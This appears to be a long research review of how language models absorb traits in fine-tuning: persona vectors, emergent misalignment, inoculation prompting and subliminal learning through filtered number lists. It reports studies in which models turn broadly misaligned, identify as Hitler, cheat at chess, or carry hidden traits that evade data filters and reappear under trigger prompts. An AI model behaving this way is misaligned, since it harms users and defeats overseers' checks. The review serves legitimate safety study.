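Suppose an activation contained only two numbers instead of thousands, and averaged (3, 1) for evil answers and (1, 2) for kind ones. The persona vector for evil would be the difference, (2, −1). Setting the multiplier α to 0.5 adds (1, −0.5) to each activation and makes the model more evil, while a negative α makes it less so. Researchers can also monitor a model by measuring how far its activations move along the vector. Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models' activations along such vectors, which could explain emergent misalignment.

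Also in 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in models that had become misaligned through different datasets. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes how they could use a direction from one model to suppress misalignment in another. One would expect this if each dataset had strengthened the same character.

### Does the model really become a villain?

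Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the persona account explains too little, because a model that had simply turned evil should be about equally evil on every topic. They measured how far each test question was from the average training question in the original model's activations, then fine-tuned the model and scored how harmful its answers were. Answers tended to be more harmful on questions closer to the training data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

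Models that were only prompted to be evil showed no consistent relation with distance. Their correlations averaged −0.08 but ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models, so the contrast is less clear than it looks from the averages. The −0.73 correlation also overstates how well distance predicts any single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best result.

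They also showed that changing only the format of the training data, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

They most directly challenge the idea of a shared direction. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (cosine −0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised them to 15.3%. Soligo and colleagues' finding therefore seems to hold for datasets in a similar format but not for all datasets.

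A weaker version of the persona account survives these objections. Fine-tuning may strengthen several characters, each of which appears mainly in contexts like those in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest something similar when they write of "conditional personas". This version fits the results on distance, but it is harder to test unless its supporters can predict which contexts will bring out which character.

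Distance allows predictions in advance, but it does not explain why a question close to insecure code should get a malicious answer rather than a careless one. It also failed to predict how answers changed when Li and colleagues reworded a question or added random tokens to the end.

What a model represents before fine-tuning seems to affect what it absorbs. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activations from before the narrow training could predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the effect of training only some layers depended on the trait. An unsafe persona spread more to other domains when training changed only the earlier layers, but the choice of layers made little difference for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing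 with users.

Neither side has a good explanation for misalignment that comes from harmless data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. These models became somewhat misaligned, while models trained on popular tastes did not. Perhaps unpopular tastes suggest a contrarian character who is also hostile in other ways, but nobody would have confidently predicted the result.

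### Asking for the trait to prevent it

Tan and colleagues tested inoculation prompting as a way to stop such traits from spreading. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it when people use the model. In the simplest test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once that instruction was removed, often still in capitals.

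The likely reason is that the instruction leaves less to learn. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The instruction then reduces the loss from 4.6 to 0.1, so training does much less to make Spanish more probable in general. To test this, Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. But when they taught it that Alice writes in capitals, "You are Alice" gave weaker protection against capitals.

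The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the misalignment that models developed from examples of insecure code, cheating on tasks and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention any flaw in the code did not reduce the misalignment.

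This suggests another explanation for Betley's control with legitimate requests. The teacher's request may have worked because it made insecure code more predictable, whether or not it made the assistant seem innocent. Calling the assistant evil also protects the model, even though it does not make the assistant seem innocent. A supporter of the persona account could reply that the instruction explains the malice, so the model's usual character does not have to change.

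If the explanation is right, an instruction should work better the more strongly it brings out the trait. Wichers and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*. In one case, an instruction that was too strong left the model with less of the trait than it started with. Bringing out the trait can be difficult. The instructions in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) often failed to produce bad advice, perhaps because the original model refused harmful requests. Asking it to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

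Inoculation often hides a trait without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation failed in one model. When tested without the instruction, seven of the other nine gave their name as Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. With the instruction, the rate rose to almost 100%. Telling the models *never* to adopt unexpected characters also made them identify as Hitler in many cases. After inoculation against insecure code, even the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could trigger misaligned answers.

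Inoculation instructions can trigger less misalignment when a model trains on answers it wrote itself. In an experiment with false answers to trivia questions, repeating the inoculation instruction made 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers misaligned after it trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after it trained on another model's. Instructions similar or opposite to the inoculation instruction no longer triggered any misalignment. But training on its own answers did not substantially help Qwen3-32B.

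Newer versions replace the ordinary words with a label the model learns specially, so that users are less likely to trigger the trait by accident. They have had mixed results:

- *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a learned label worked well against cheating on programming tests but failed on two other tasks. In one of these, the label itself became an instruction to be mean.
- In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), mentioning quarantine in the prompt raised the misalignment rate from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions like those in training, and from 0.17 to 0.37 on others. Negating the original instruction often still triggered the behaviour.

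Developers also have to know which examples to inoculate. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that when bad examples were overlooked, the trait leaked into ordinary use, and it leaked more as more examples were missed. Inoculating some clean examples by mistake did little harm. With insecure code or bad medical advice, an expert could find most of the bad examples by reading them. Reading would not help with a list of numbers written by a model with a preference for owls, although Tan and colleagues found early signs that inoculation can also block that kind of transmission.

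## How can a model acquire a trait from unrelated data?

Someone who read every recipe in a poisoned dataset could work out what was wrong with them, but reading the lists of numbers generated by an owl-loving model would not reveal its preference. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this transmission of traits through seemingly unrelated data in *Subliminal Learning*, and *Nature* published their work in April 2026.

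### The number experiment

The basic experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers take a language model and add a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of every conversation, that tells it that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue thousands of lists of random numbers, and it replies with more numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. They throw away every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators in the required format.
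4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. This is the student.
5. They ask the student questions such as "What's your favorite animal?" and count how often it names the owl.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that when GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favourite. The control is needed because training on any numbers might change which animals a model names. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference in Qwen2.5-7B, a small, openly available model. It chose the cat in 3.1% of answers before training, 2.9% after training on numbers from an ordinary teacher, and 91.1% after training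 on numbers from a teacher whose favourite was the cat.

Computer code and written-out reasoning about maths problems can also transmit traits, and the traits can be harmful. Cloud and colleagues trained a student on lists of numbers from a teacher with emergent misalignment. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers. A student trained on the teacher's mathematical reasoning also gave harmful answers, although the researchers had kept only correct solutions that showed no misalignment.

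Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filtering missed some meaningful references to the traits. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Cloud replies that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones go with a trait. The trait also generally fails to pass between model families, and *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* limits the effect to teachers and students with the same or "behaviourally matched" base models. This failure across families is the better reply to Hickok, because any capable model should be able to learn from an overlooked reference to owls.

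### Why copying one answer changes another

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the starting point matters. It applies when a teacher and a student begin with identical weights and training then changes the teacher slightly. If the student takes one very small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its weights move towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them.

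A model with only two weights shows how this works:

output = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

Both weights start at 0. The teacher trains on the input (1, 1), for which the right answer is 2. Its output is 0, so the loss, defined as half the squared error, is 2, and its slope is −2 for each weight. With a learning rate of 0.5, one gradient step changes the teacher's weights by (1, 1), and it now gives the right answer.

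The student never sees that input. It trains on (1, 0), where the teacher's output is 1 and its own is 0. The slope of its loss is −1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, so with the same learning rate its step is (0.5, 0). To compare the two changes, multiply them weight by weight and add the results:

1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.5

A positive total means that the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction.

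The step also lowers the teacher's own loss, which is measured on the input (1, 1), even though the student copied the teacher only on a different input. To first order, treating the slopes as constant, the loss changes by −2 × 0.5 + −2 × 0 = −1. The exact drop is slightly smaller, at 0.875, because the student's output for (1, 1) rises from 0 to 0.5 and the loss falls from 2 to 1.125.

The theorem does not give the size of the improvement, which can be zero. For the input (1, −1), the teacher and student both output 0, so training on it does not change the student.

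The guarantee no longer holds if the student and teacher start from different weights. A student that began with weights (2, 0) would already give the right answer for (1, 1). But for (1, 0) it would output 2 where the teacher outputs 1, so copying the teacher would lower its first weight to 1.5 and make its answer for (1, 1) worse. Cloud compares a network to pushpins joined by strings. Pulling one string to match the teacher's network also pulls the rest of the student's network closer, but only if the two networks were very similar to begin with.

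Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on pictures of digits. The student starts with the teacher's initial weights and learns to copy only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. Although its training includes no digits and none of the teacher's classifications of them, the student can then recognise digits much better than chance.

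### From one step to many

The theorem covers only one training step, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran the digit experiment 100 times. The students recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

At each step, they compared the direction that would best copy the teacher's extra outputs with the direction that would best improve digit recognition. The two directions were slightly aligned on 78% of steps. The average cosine between them was only 0.0075.

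Kitkana and Arora tested whether such slight agreement mattered by removing it. Whenever a training step would have helped with digits, they subtracted the part that helped and kept the rest. The students copied the extra outputs as well as before, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10%. Slight agreement, repeated over many steps, therefore accounts for practically all of what this network learned about digits.

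Li and colleagues explain the bias with a kernel, which measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the output for another. In the two-weight model, the kernel is found by multiplying the inputs place by place and adding, so for (1, 1) and (1, 0) it is 1. It comes into the calculation twice. Training the teacher on (1, 1) changed its output for (1, 0), and copying that output changed the student's output for (1, 1):

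change in the student's output = 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 0.5

The first two numbers are the learning rates, the next two are both the kernel, and the last is the teacher's original error. Because the kernel appears twice, the product contains a square and cannot be negative. In a real network the kernel depends on the weights, so a student that starts from different weights has a different kernel from its teacher, and the product can be positive or negative.

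Over many steps, the weights drift and the teacher learns from many different images, which adds other terms to the calculation. Li and colleagues argue that these terms behave like noise and average out, while the squared term accumulates. They don't prove that the noise averages out, but if it does, that would explain the weak, persistent agreement that Kitkana and Arora measured. In Li and colleagues' digit experiment, students reached 75% accuracy with the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% with different ones.

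The kernel analysis also predicts that random inputs should transmit more than realistic ones, because they activate more of the network. Noise transmitted more than real pictures of digits did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats appeared in 91% of answers after training on random numbers, 63% after gibberish and 34% after answers to medical questions. If this holds generally, experiments with number lists overstate how much a trait would spread through ordinary text.

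The theorem does not strictly cover the owl experiment, because only a prompt makes the teacher prefer owls. The teacher's weights are the same as the student's, so there is no weight change for the student to move towards. A full explanation must show how the prompt affects the numbers the teacher generates and how training on those numbers changes what the student says about animals.

### Entangled tokens, divergence tokens or a steering vector?

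In 2025 Amir Zur and colleagues proposed entangled tokens as an explanation. A model has far more tokens than internal dimensions to represent them, so it cannot adjust every token's probability independently. Making "owl" more probable may also make "087" more probable. Conversely, putting "087" in a prompt can make a model favour owls. On this account, a teacher model that favours owls writes certain numbers slightly more often than usual, and a student model that learns to write them becomes more likely to say "owl".

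Simon Schrodi and colleagues then removed the entangled tokens from the training data, and students still acquired the trait. They traced the signal to divergence tokens, the few places in a list where teachers with different traits would write different things. For example, after "412, 5" an owl-loving teacher might favour 3 next and a cat-loving teacher 7, while the two would agree at most other places. When Schrodi and colleagues excluded these tokens from the student's training, most of the effect disappeared.

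That finding shows where the signal is in the data, but not how a choice between digits becomes a liking for owls. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that both the prompt and the training act mainly through a single steering vector. They calculated the teacher's vector much like a persona vector, as the difference between the teacher's average activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral one. The student's vector was the change in its average activation after fine-tuning.

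As training went on, the student's vector pointed more and more in the same direction as the teacher's. This did not happen when students trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. This correlation alone does not show that the vectors cause the trait, so Blank and colleagues tested whether each vector was sufficient and necessary to produce it.

| Test | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the teacher's vector sufficient? | Generated the numbers with the vector and no trait prompt | Students acquired the trait |
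| Is the teacher's vector necessary? | Kept the trait prompt but removed the vector | Nearly all of the effect disappeared |
| Is the student's vector sufficient? | Added the vector to the original model without fine-tuning it | The model expressed the trait much more often |
| Is the student's vector necessary? | Undid the student's change along the vector | More than half of the trait disappeared |

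A vector that makes a model talk about cats also changes its choice of digits in ways that are unrelated to cats and specific to that model. The filter removes anything about cats and leaves the digits. The student can predict those digits better by learning the vector, which then also makes it talk about cats when someone asks about animals. When Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, students learned those too but acquired no recognisable trait, because the vectors did not represent anything.

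This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B and found a correlation of 0.75 between how strongly steering promoted an animal and how often the trained student named it. Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not acquire a preference for any of them.

The results for the student are less complete than those for the teacher. Adding the student's vector did not fully reproduce the preference for cats, and removing it did not fully eliminate the preference. Blank and colleagues therefore do not claim that a vector explains the whole effect.

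They also found that the effect depends on how the training program sets the size of each step. The effect appeared with Adam, a common method that scales the step separately for each weight. With plain gradient descent, the rule in the theorem, students learned to predict the numbers about as well but did not acquire the trait, because a few weights with very large slopes dominated the training. Another team reports getting the effect with plain gradient descent after adjusting the settings, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this. The digit network does not need separate scaling for each weight, so the theorem alone does not explain what happens in language models.

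Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's output changed the probability of 30 traits, then tested how well several explanations predicted the pattern of gains in 12 settings. The effects of steering with the teacher's vector correlated with the students' gains at 0.35 to 0.81, while two measures based on entangled tokens correlated at −0.13 to 0.44. A third measure, which compared how two traits changed the teacher's output overall, did nearly as well as steering. Overall shifts in the teacher's output therefore help predict the gains, but a few special tokens do not explain them.

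Zhao and Zhong also found that students often acquire something close to the teacher's trait rather than the trait itself. For example, a teacher that liked emerald raised the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's own trait gained the most in the other 25% of cases, compared with about 3% expected by chance among 30 traits, so the transfer was not random.

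Students also probably do not always acquire a *preference*. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat in 39% of answers, almost as often as the students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). They had apparently learned to mention cats, whether the teacher loved or hated them. The result was different for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it and 3% if their teacher hated it. Researchers who use only teachers with a favourite cannot tell whether students have learned to like something or just to mention it.

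### Does the effect depend on LoRA and the prompt?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. They varied the rank of the LoRA add-on and found that transfer was usually strongest at intermediate ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, but a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. When they fine-tuned all the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared.

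The effect also depended on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as "Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" and a helpful assistant. Nief and colleagues used this prompt when training students at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. When tested with the same prompt, the students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers. With an empty prompt, they did so in 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%.

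They then enabled or disabled the LoRA add-on at individual words of the prompt. For cats and eagles, enabling it only at "Qwen" preserved most of the effect, and disabling it only there removed most of the effect. The student seems to have linked the trait to a name that appeared in every training example. Conditional misalignment depends on the prompt in a similar way.

Sensitivity to the prompt can also strengthen the effect. When the prompt in both training and testing identified the model as ChatGPT, students mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers. Developers often give a model the same system prompt in every conversation, so a trait that depends on that prompt could still appear constantly.

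*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) disputes part of the finding about rank. Lower ranks need higher learning rates, and when the researchers chose the best learning rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank rose from 1 to 256. Nief and colleagues may therefore have found weak transfer at the lowest ranks because their learning rates were too low. Full fine-tuning did not transfer the preference in either paper, at least with about 26,000 training examples. Blank and colleagues found the same in three models.

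This may be because a model has many ways to match the teacher's digits when all its weights can change, such as learning which digits are common. A small add-on has fewer options, and the easiest may be to shift the whole model toward the teacher. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees the direction of a small step but not that the step will be large enough to change the model's favourite animal.

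These results do not show that the effect is unimportant or unreal, although the word "artifact" may suggest it. LoRA is a standard way to fine-tune models, and subliminal learning also occurs without it in the digit network, where all the weights can change. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest and most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose the service's method, so nobody outside the company can say whether those results depended on LoRA. However, for language models whose training researchers can inspect, there is no evidence that a preference transfers under full fine-tuning.

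### Other data, images and new skills

The effect also occurs with data other than numbers. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, transmitted animal preferences through eight kinds of data not previously used for this. For five of them, the teacher continued lists of colours, names, chemical elements, musical instruments or minerals. For the other three, it solved maths problems, answered common-sense questions or summarised news stories.

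At least some preferences transferred in all eight, but unevenly. Lists of names transferred preferences well for all nine animals tested. With news summaries, students of a whale-loving teacher named the whale nearly 100% of the time, but a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all. For the two reasoning tasks, the effect was weak until the test questions included an instruction to reason step by step, which supports Nief and colleagues' point about matching the training context.

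Amjith and colleagues found that training on numbers can change how a model represents pictures. They used a model that processes both text and images, trained it only on number lists, and measured how it represented photographs of unrelated things, such as clouds. In 53 of 56 students, these representations moved towards those of pictures of the teacher's favourite thing. When the favourite was an animal or a colour, they moved about 5% of the distance on average.

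They then used the students as the part of an image generator that interprets the user's request. Given the request "My favorite cute creature", the generator drew cats 8.9 percentage points more often with a cat student than with the original model. Some other animals also became more common, but favourite colours and art styles hardly affected the pictures. This seems to be because a slight shift across the whole request can change which animal appears, while the colour of a dress depends mainly on the word "dress".

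In the most demanding test, a student must acquire a skill it never had. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, created a small network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. No text on the internet could describe this mapping. They trained a teacher on 50,000 examples until it could predict the outputs well, then had it continue lists of words and answer general questions. They removed digits and words related to the task from the teacher's responses and trained a student on what remained.

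They scored predictions by R², the share of the variation in the right answers that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and always giving the average answer scores 0. The teacher scored 0.92 and the student 0.38. The best formula that just adds up multiples of the four inputs scored 0.27, so the student had learned something about the network beyond a linear trend. The effect was weaker in two repeats with other random networks.

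This result required more information than the owl experiment. The student saw the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens at each position, after filtering, and not just the token the teacher chose. When it trained on the chosen words alone, it learned to answer with four numbers but scored 0.00. Dubiński and colleagues had more success with three other traits:

| Trait | Teacher | Student | Comparison | Student's training data |
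|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a list of words | 95.2% correct | 59.8% correct | 27.3% for the original model | Ordinary text answers |
| Answering in French if the question includes a woman's name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% for men's names | Probabilities for number lists |
| Trying to cheat in a chess game it cannot win honestly | Nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% for the original model | Probabilities for number lists |

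The French habit also transferred through ordinary number lists, but this took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17%. The letter-counting result is more relevant to everyday distillation because the student trained on 11,000 ordinary answers without seeing any probabilities. The student was also building on an ability the original model already had.

These skills are a problem for the claim that a single vector carries the trait. Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector directly on the number-prediction task, and it scored 0.39, about the same as the student. But when they added 0.5 to every input, so the inputs were no longer whole numbers, the vector's score fell to 0.11 and the student's only to 0.29. In letter counting, the model steered by the vector never correctly gave a count above 10, the highest in the vector's training, while the student was still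 right 11% of the time. The vector acted at only one layer of the model, so several vectors might do better. A single vector may still be enough for a preference that a short prompt can produce, the kind of trait Blank and colleagues mainly studied.

Egan, Amjith, Dubiński and their respective colleagues show that subliminal learning extends well beyond favourite animals and lists of numbers. But they all used LoRA, so their experiments do not answer the objection that the effect depends on it. In several experiments, Dubiński and colleagues also applied LoRA to only certain parts of the model, which strengthened the effect but is not standard practice. Commercial distillation uses much larger and more varied datasets, and nobody has yet established how much of a teacher's character a student model acquires from them.

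## Which human findings predict what neural networks pick up?

Some researchers have given language models the same tasks psychologists give people, which allows a direct comparison. Other human findings have no matching experiment on models, but they still suggest predictions about networks, and existing research on models provides evidence for or against them.

### Artificial languages

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) adapted three human experiments for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Only o3-mini reasons before it answers. The models learned only from the prompt, so their weights did not change.

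In one experiment, learners study nine invented nouns, such as "mawg". Some take the regular plural ending *-ka*, and each of the others has its own ending. The regular nouns are the most common, so *-ka* appears on 76% of plurals when five nouns are regular and on 59% when three are. When learners then form the plurals of new nouns, adults use *-ka* a little less often than they encountered it.

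Another experiment uses sentences made of two phrases, each with a marker word followed by a content word. The marker *alt* goes with one set of content words and *erd* with another. Learners get 24 correct sentences, then judge 96 new ones. In the third experiment, they judge letter strings from an artificial grammar and find out after each answer whether they were right.

| Task | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
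|---|---|---|---|
| Used *-ka* for new nouns when five of nine were regular | 65% | 42% | 76% |
| Used *-ka* for new nouns when three of nine were regular | 52% | 5% | 57% |
| Improved at judging two-phrase sentences during the test | Yes | No | No |
| Improved at judging letter strings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Found the simpler letter grammar easier | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Overall scores can mislead. In the phrase task, GPT-4o made slightly fewer errors than people, but of a different kind. People soon learned the word order but had trouble learning which markers went with which content words. GPT-4o and o3-mini rejected every incorrect sentence, but GPT-4o accepted only about 60% of the correct ones and o3-mini almost none. In many runs, o3-mini wrote that it had accepted only exact matches to the sentences it had seen.

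Ma and Xu call their study exploratory. They ran each model 15 times on each version of the noun task, but with only three different orders of the material. They set GPT-4o to always choose its most probable answer, so runs with the same order were probably almost identical. o3-mini's use of *-ka* fell by 19 percentage points between the two versions, compared with 13 for people. Ma and Xu concluded that o3-mini resembled adults partly because its drop was not statistically significant, but 15 runs could easily miss a real difference.

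It is also doubtful that this was implicit learning. The prompts told the models that a test was coming, and the models matched people most closely on the letter task, where both groups got feedback on every answer.

People do worse at artificial grammar tasks when they have to explain their reasoning, and this finding did carry over to language models. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Liu and colleagues found that models do worse on such tasks when they reason step by step. In Ma and Xu's letter task, GPT-4o did somewhat better than the reasoning model o3-mini, which fits this finding, but o3-mini was much closer to people on the plurals.

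### Reusing a sentence form

English speakers can say "The girl gave the boy the ball" or "The girl gave the ball to the boy". After hearing one of these forms, people are more likely to use it themselves, even with different words. This effect is called structural priming and, unlike social priming, is well established. Rarer forms have a stronger influence, a distinctive feature called the inverse frequency effect. For example, hearing a verb in its less usual form affects what people say next more than hearing it in its usual one.

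Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, looked for both effects in models such as GPT-2 and Llama-2. They compared the probability of a sentence after an earlier sentence in the same form and after one in the other form:

priming effect = log P(sentence after same form) − log P(sentence after other form)

If the two probabilities are 0.002 and 0.001, the effect is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. As in people, more surprising earlier sentences had larger effects.

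Priming in the models also differed from priming in people. It was much stronger when sentences shared small words such as "to" and "the", which matters little in people. "Gave the boy the ball" had the stronger effect in models, while "gave the ball to the boy" usually does in people. The same principle may explain this reversal. The models favoured the form with "to" for most verbs, while some studies find that American speakers favour the other form, so models and people may each respond more to the form that is rarer for them.

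A common explanation of the inverse frequency effect is that people learn from their errors, so a surprising sentence changes their expectations more. Gradient training works similarly because, with the usual loss, a training step pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. This factor is 0.9 for a token given a probability of 10% and 0.1 for one given 90%. A fine-tuned model should therefore show the effect almost automatically, and *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2024) reports it in a small version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on single sentences.

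The effect is more surprising in prompting, which involves no gradient step. GPT-2 did not show it at any of three sizes. Llama-2 and GPT-3 did, but reliably only in some conditions, mostly when the recipient was a pronoun, as in "gave her a book". Zhou and colleagues concluded that larger models compute something like an error signal as they process a prompt. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that models may instead learn to reproduce a pattern already present in human writing.

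Later work has not settled this. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026), adding steering vectors taken from earlier sentences made Llama models more likely to reuse the grammatical form of those sentences, an effect known as priming. Editing the part of the vector that represented a verb's usual form changed the strength of the priming as expected. But surprising sentences prime more strongly, and the vectors alone did not reproduce this difference, so they capture only part of a prompt's effect.

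Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, had seven base models complete sentences such as "The student sent the…" after a sentence in one form or the other. Both forms became more common after a matching sentence. The rarer form had the larger relative increase, but the more common form had the larger absolute one. For example, if the rarer form rose from 2% to 4% and the more common form from 10% to 16%, the rarer form would double but gain only two percentage points, compared with six for the other. So whether the models show the inverse frequency effect depends on whether the increase is measured in relative or absolute terms. The team did not give the same sentences to people.

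The inverse frequency effect is the best example here of a specific human finding that also appeared in models. However, a prompt's influence ends with the conversation, while an absorbed trait is stored in the weights. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) compares learning from a prompt and learning through weight changes to two ways people learn, inferring rules quickly and learning gradually by trial and error. By this comparison, trait absorption is closer to gradual learning, which the artificial-language tasks did not test in models.

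### Learning regularities without instruction

People pick up regularities that nobody points out to them. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes an experiment by Persaud and colleagues in which people incidentally encountered strings from an artificial grammar. They did better than chance on a surprise test, but did not bet optimally on their answers until they were told the rules. One would therefore expect neural networks to learn regularities that are never stated in their training data.

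People pick up regularities that nobody points out to them, and experiments show that neural networks do too. Treutlein and colleagues' models inferred from a list of distances that a made-up city name stood for Paris, though no training example said so. Psychology deserves little credit for predicting this, because the way networks learn already implies it. Using an unstated regularity lowers a network's training loss, whereas a person who retypes letter strings gains nothing by noticing the grammar behind them.

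The betting result has no clear counterpart in networks. The workshop paper simulated it by training networks for 3 passes through the data in an "implicit" condition and 12 in an "explicit" one. This design assumes that awareness comes from more training, so it cannot test whether networks have anything like awareness.

### Surface form and context

Much of what people learn about an artificial grammar is tied to the letters they saw and carries over only partly to new letters. If networks learn in a similar way, an absorbed trait should appear mainly in contexts that resemble training, and unevenly elsewhere.

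Several experiments support this. Students of a wolf-loving teacher mostly lost the preference when the system prompt changed, and the model trained on poisonous fish recipes misbehaved more when the user mentioned fishing. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) strengthened subliminal learning by adding 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt during both training and testing. With this change, two Llama models acquired teacher preferences that they had barely picked up before. Hu and colleagues had guessed that extra tokens would give the student more room to store something equivalent to the teacher's prompt.

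But traits can spread much further in neural networks than human research suggests. A model trained on insecure code may say that machines should enslave humanity, whereas we would not expect memorising letter strings to change a person's politics. Human research also does not reliably predict which surface details affect models, as their sensitivity to the words "to" and "the" shows.

Experiments therefore support the expectation that transfer is uneven, but not that it is narrow. The only evidence that it is uneven for the same reason in people and networks is that the results look similar. People may remember fragments of strings, and a student model may associate a trait with its system prompt, but no experiment has shown that these are the same process.

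### Stated reasons and relations

People prefer a health product that prevents a symptom to one that causes it, even when both have appeared with the symptom equally often. By analogy, a stated reason in the training data should change what a network absorbs.

This holds when the data's meaning suggests the trait. Models trained on insecure code did not become broadly misaligned if the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. Inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted trait during training, also reduces the trait's spread. These experiments changed the instructions but kept the bad answers.

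But the explanation probably differs between people and models. In people, the relation seems to matter because it changes what they believe about the product. In models, even an instruction to be evil protects them, perhaps because it makes the bad answers more predictable. Many of these models still misbehave when a prompt resembles their training data.

The stated meaning of a text may not help predict whether a network picks up a trait when details unrelated to the trait transmit it. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, cite experiments by Gisler, He and Qiu in which a teacher model's preference passed to student models through faithful paraphrases, even when the text explicitly contradicted the preference. This result is closer to the associative account of human liking, in which pairing two things affects liking regardless of what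 people know about how they are related, although experiments on people have counted against that account.

The expectation therefore holds for traits that a reader could infer from the data, but probably not for hidden ones. Experiments support both claims, though there is much less evidence for the second. The comparison with human beliefs shows only a resemblance.

### When a test finds nothing

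Most individual awareness tests in contextual cuing studies gave non-significant results, but Vadillo and colleagues' meta-analysis showed that participants as a group did recognise some of the displays. If tests on training data are similarly insensitive, a filter may miss a trait that a more sensitive test would detect.

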